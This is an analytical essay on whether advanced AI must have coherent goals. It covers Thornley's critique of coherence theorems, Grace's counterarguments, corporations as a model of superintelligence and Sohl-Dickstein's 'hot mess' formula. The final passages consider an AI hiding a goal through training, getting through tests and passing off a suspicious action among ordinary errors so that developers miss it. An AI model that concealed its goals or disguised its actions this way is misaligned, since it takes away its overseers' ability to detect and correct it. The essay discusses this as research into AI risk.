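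AI researchers often wrote that certain theorems prove that an agent risks following a dominated strategy, and so needlessly losing something it values, if it doesn't maximize expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems and found that none of them proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions.

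| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or likes both equally |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C |
| Independence | An agent that prefers A to B still does so when both come with the same chance of getting C instead |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse |

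The theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, since they describe bets certain to lose money, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies but assumes completeness and transitivity.

Thornley thinks Omohundro's argument fails because Omohundro assumes that an agent without circular preferences must have complete ones, meaning that it can rank all its options. The person who couldn't decide between nursing and teaching had no circular preferences, but they had a gap in their preferences because they couldn't rank the two jobs. If they had liked the jobs equally, the $100 bonus would have made them choose teaching.

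An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid needless losses by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley showed that an agent following this policy never has to act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming.

Suppose an agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy would cause trouble only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left the agent with C, which is worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A at the start.

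Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions all assume completeness, so agents with gaps can resist them too. They can still exploit agents like the academic with three contracts, who could compare every pair of offers. Thornley also distinguishes what rationality requires, which was Gustafsson's subject, from how advanced AI systems will behave.

A reply in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* suggests testing choices that supposedly can't fit expected utility by working out how to extract money from whoever makes them. An agent that follows Thornley's policy should pass this test if it remembers everything it has turned down. Copies of an AI that kept separate records might fail it, because one copy might accept an option without knowing that another had turned down something better.

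Thornley's objection seems to refute the claim that advanced AI must maximize expected utility, but it does not refute the weaker claim that capable agents will usually avoid throwing away things they value.

Grace accepts that there is some pressure towards consistency, but doubts that it reliably produces a sensible utility function. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its preferences rank oranges both above and below pears, so it decides to value the two equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, and now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, so its preferences are still circular. Grace thinks most such corrections probably help, but she doesn't know.

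She adds that any pressure towards consistency has a finite strength. Researchers would have to measure how fast it changes a particular system and how far the system must change before it becomes dangerous. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that existing work answers her objections or that slightly restating the argument for risk avoids them. For instance, the argument does not need a perfect maximizer if it requires an AI to pursue a harmful goal only as steadily as a determined person would.

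### Consistency without a single goal

Even if the arguments from exploitation and self-improvement succeeded completely, they would imply that an agent's choices are consistent, but not that its goals are unified. An agent can consistently trade off many unrelated goals and protect all of them. Omohundro explained why an agent would guard its goals by imagining a malicious arsonist who persuades a book-loving agent to burn books. An agent that loved both books and gardening would have just as much reason to refuse.

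Omohundro listed some unusual cases in which an agent would change its own utility function. If storing the function took a lot of memory, the agent might delete parts it never expected to use, which would leave it with fewer goals. It might also add a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals so that they would believe its threats. This new goal would conflict with the old ones whenever taking revenge set them back. Self-modification could therefore make an agent's goals more or less unified, depending on its circumstances.

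The pressure to reorganize also depends on how far ahead an agent's goals extend. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argued that the more unbounded an agent's goals are, the more it should work on making itself coherent before doing anything else. If an agent spent a week reorganizing itself and became 1 per cent more effective, it would gain about seven hours of work over the next month, which is less than the week it spent, but a year of work over the next century.

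An AI that cares only about completing today's tax return has little reason to make its preferences more consistent. One with very long-term goals might do so, but then use that consistency to pursue many unrelated projects more efficiently. The choice experiments and the exploitation arguments therefore share a weakness as evidence about AI, because both are about consistent trade-offs, while the fear is of a system that directs everything it does towards one goal.

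### Corporations as a model of superintelligence

Corporations seem to offer a way to test these predictions before more powerful machines exist. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video by Robert Miles, explains the comparison between corporations and artificial general intelligence (AGI). A corporation can outperform individual humans at many kinds of thinking, and it pursues goals, such as profit, that differ from humanity's. Some people conclude that corporations need much tighter control. Others point out that corporations have helped make people much richer, which suggests that a superintelligence with imperfect goals need not be a disaster. Someone who accepts the hot mess theory can use the comparison to argue that superintelligent machines will be as disorganized as large companies.

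*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations are intelligent. Economists model them as having preferences, and they have great power to get what they prefer, especially if their computers count as part of them. The essay also reports that the AI risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser doubts this, because he considers organizations less versatile than a single human.

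AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three categories of superintelligence: thinking much faster than people, combining many minds, and thinking qualitatively better than people. Corporations come closest to the second, but Bostrom reserved the term for groups far more powerful than any that exist. Grace gives an example of how combining minds differs from thinking better. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to level 9 on some scale of difficulty, and nobody can solve one at level 10, then perhaps humanity as a whole can't either.

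The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He thinks corporations often seem strategically dumber than their chief executives. Theorists expect a superintelligence to try to survive, protect its goals and improve its decisions, because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. Corporations do these things only sometimes. Their executives may be lazy when facing competition, and their employees will not do everything they can to keep the company alive. A corporation also has no written utility function to protect, and it generally doesn't even run an internal prediction market, where staff could bet on, for example, whether a product will be ready on time.

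This is a good answer to anyone who treats corporations as small superintelligences. It also weakens the case that superintelligent AI will be a hot mess, because a company's disorder may come from human limitations that such an AI would not have. But several of Yudkowsky's examples are of incoherence. If corporations don't count as superintelligent because they are incoherent, the claim that superintelligence is coherent becomes true by definition. An AI system that designed new medicines and ran whole industries would be extremely capable, even if some of its parts did less than they could and worked against one another.

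Grace instead restates the usual argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". In her version, corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they have more power than individuals, so they should eventually take control of the future from humans. People generally don't think corporations threaten human survival, so she concludes that the argument proves too much.

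One could answer that corporations consist of humans, aren't smart enough or aren't coherent enough. Grace replies that the argument about AI should then mention these differences and explain why they don't apply to AI. That is fair, and the point about humans may be the easiest to explain. A company that ordered its staff to poison a city would quickly lose most of them, while copies of one AI model might all obey or all refuse.

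### How an incoherent agent can still be dangerous

A creature doesn't need unified goals to destroy a weaker one. To support this point, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* relies on a comment that the writer known as Gwern made about the 2023 survey, retelling Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the point of view of amoebas. In Gwern's version, some amoebas worry that humans will wipe them out with bleach and soap to produce more food. An amoeba researcher finds that humans are much less coherent than amoebas and concludes that this is unlikely. But people kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink, usually without thinking about them.

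Gwern's argument shows that coherence isn't necessary for causing harm, but it doesn't refute Sohl-Dickstein's expectation that incoherent AI would cause harm like that of industrial accidents. An amoeba that dies in a sink is more like the victim of an accident than of a plot. Gwern and Sohl-Dickstein still disagree about how bad such accidents could be. A commenter on the 2026 reply made a similar point about deliberate action, arguing that an agent only needs opinions about how things should be, because if it is much more capable than a nearby ant colony, the ants' opinions won't matter for long.

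Intelligence doesn't always bring this kind of power. Grace points out that elephants don't rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also matter, and an AI might start with none of them. The comparison with amoebas is most convincing for an AI whose advantage in capability, not just in test scores, is already enormous.

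Sohl-Dickstein's own formula, capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently, allows for incoherent agents that get a lot done.

| Agent | Capability | Fraction applied coherently | Effective capability | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| More capable | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 70 |

The more capable agent is much less coherent but almost four times as effective. Its coherent fraction would have to fall below 0.08 before it became less effective than the less capable one. If another tenfold increase in capability reduced coherence by the same proportion, the coherent fraction would be about 0.11 and effective capability about 113. In general, if coherence is proportional to capability raised to the power −a, effectiveness rises with capability as long as a is less than 1. In this example a is about 0.43, but nobody has estimated it for real agents.

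The less capable agent has 2 units of effort that do nothing for its objective, and the more capable one has 70. Some of this effort may be harmless, but some may cause damage. More capable agents may go wrong less often and still do more damage when they do. Gwern compared the problem to insurance. If a company sells 10,000 similar, independent policies instead of 100, its total losses become ten times less variable as a share of the expected amount, but ten times more variable in dollars.

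The formula is easy to misuse because many measures of capability already include the effects of incoherence. If an AI completes half of a set of long software projects, that result already reflects the times it lost track of what it was doing. Multiplying that result by a coherence fraction would count those failures twice.

Sohl-Dickstein thought that an incoherent AI's faults would be visible at every stage of development, while a coherent system with the wrong goal might cooperate until it could do serious harm. This warning is useful if the faults appear in tests before they matter, but it may not help much with rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will probably not appear in 1,000 tests, but it will occur about 100 times a day in a model that does a million tasks daily.

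*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that a deceptive system could look merely erratic. If so, scattered mistakes would also not rule out a hidden aim. But the deception would require a lot of consistency. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that an AI would need an unusually stable goal to hide it throughout training, because training might otherwise change the goal. The AI would also have to keep up the deception in test after test. If it behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of tests, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a slip.

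But developers would have to recognize the slip. They would probably investigate if an otherwise reliable model copied a password it didn't need. If the model also deleted files by accident, emailed the wrong customers and sometimes answered in the wrong language, they might fix the password problem along with the others without asking why it happened.
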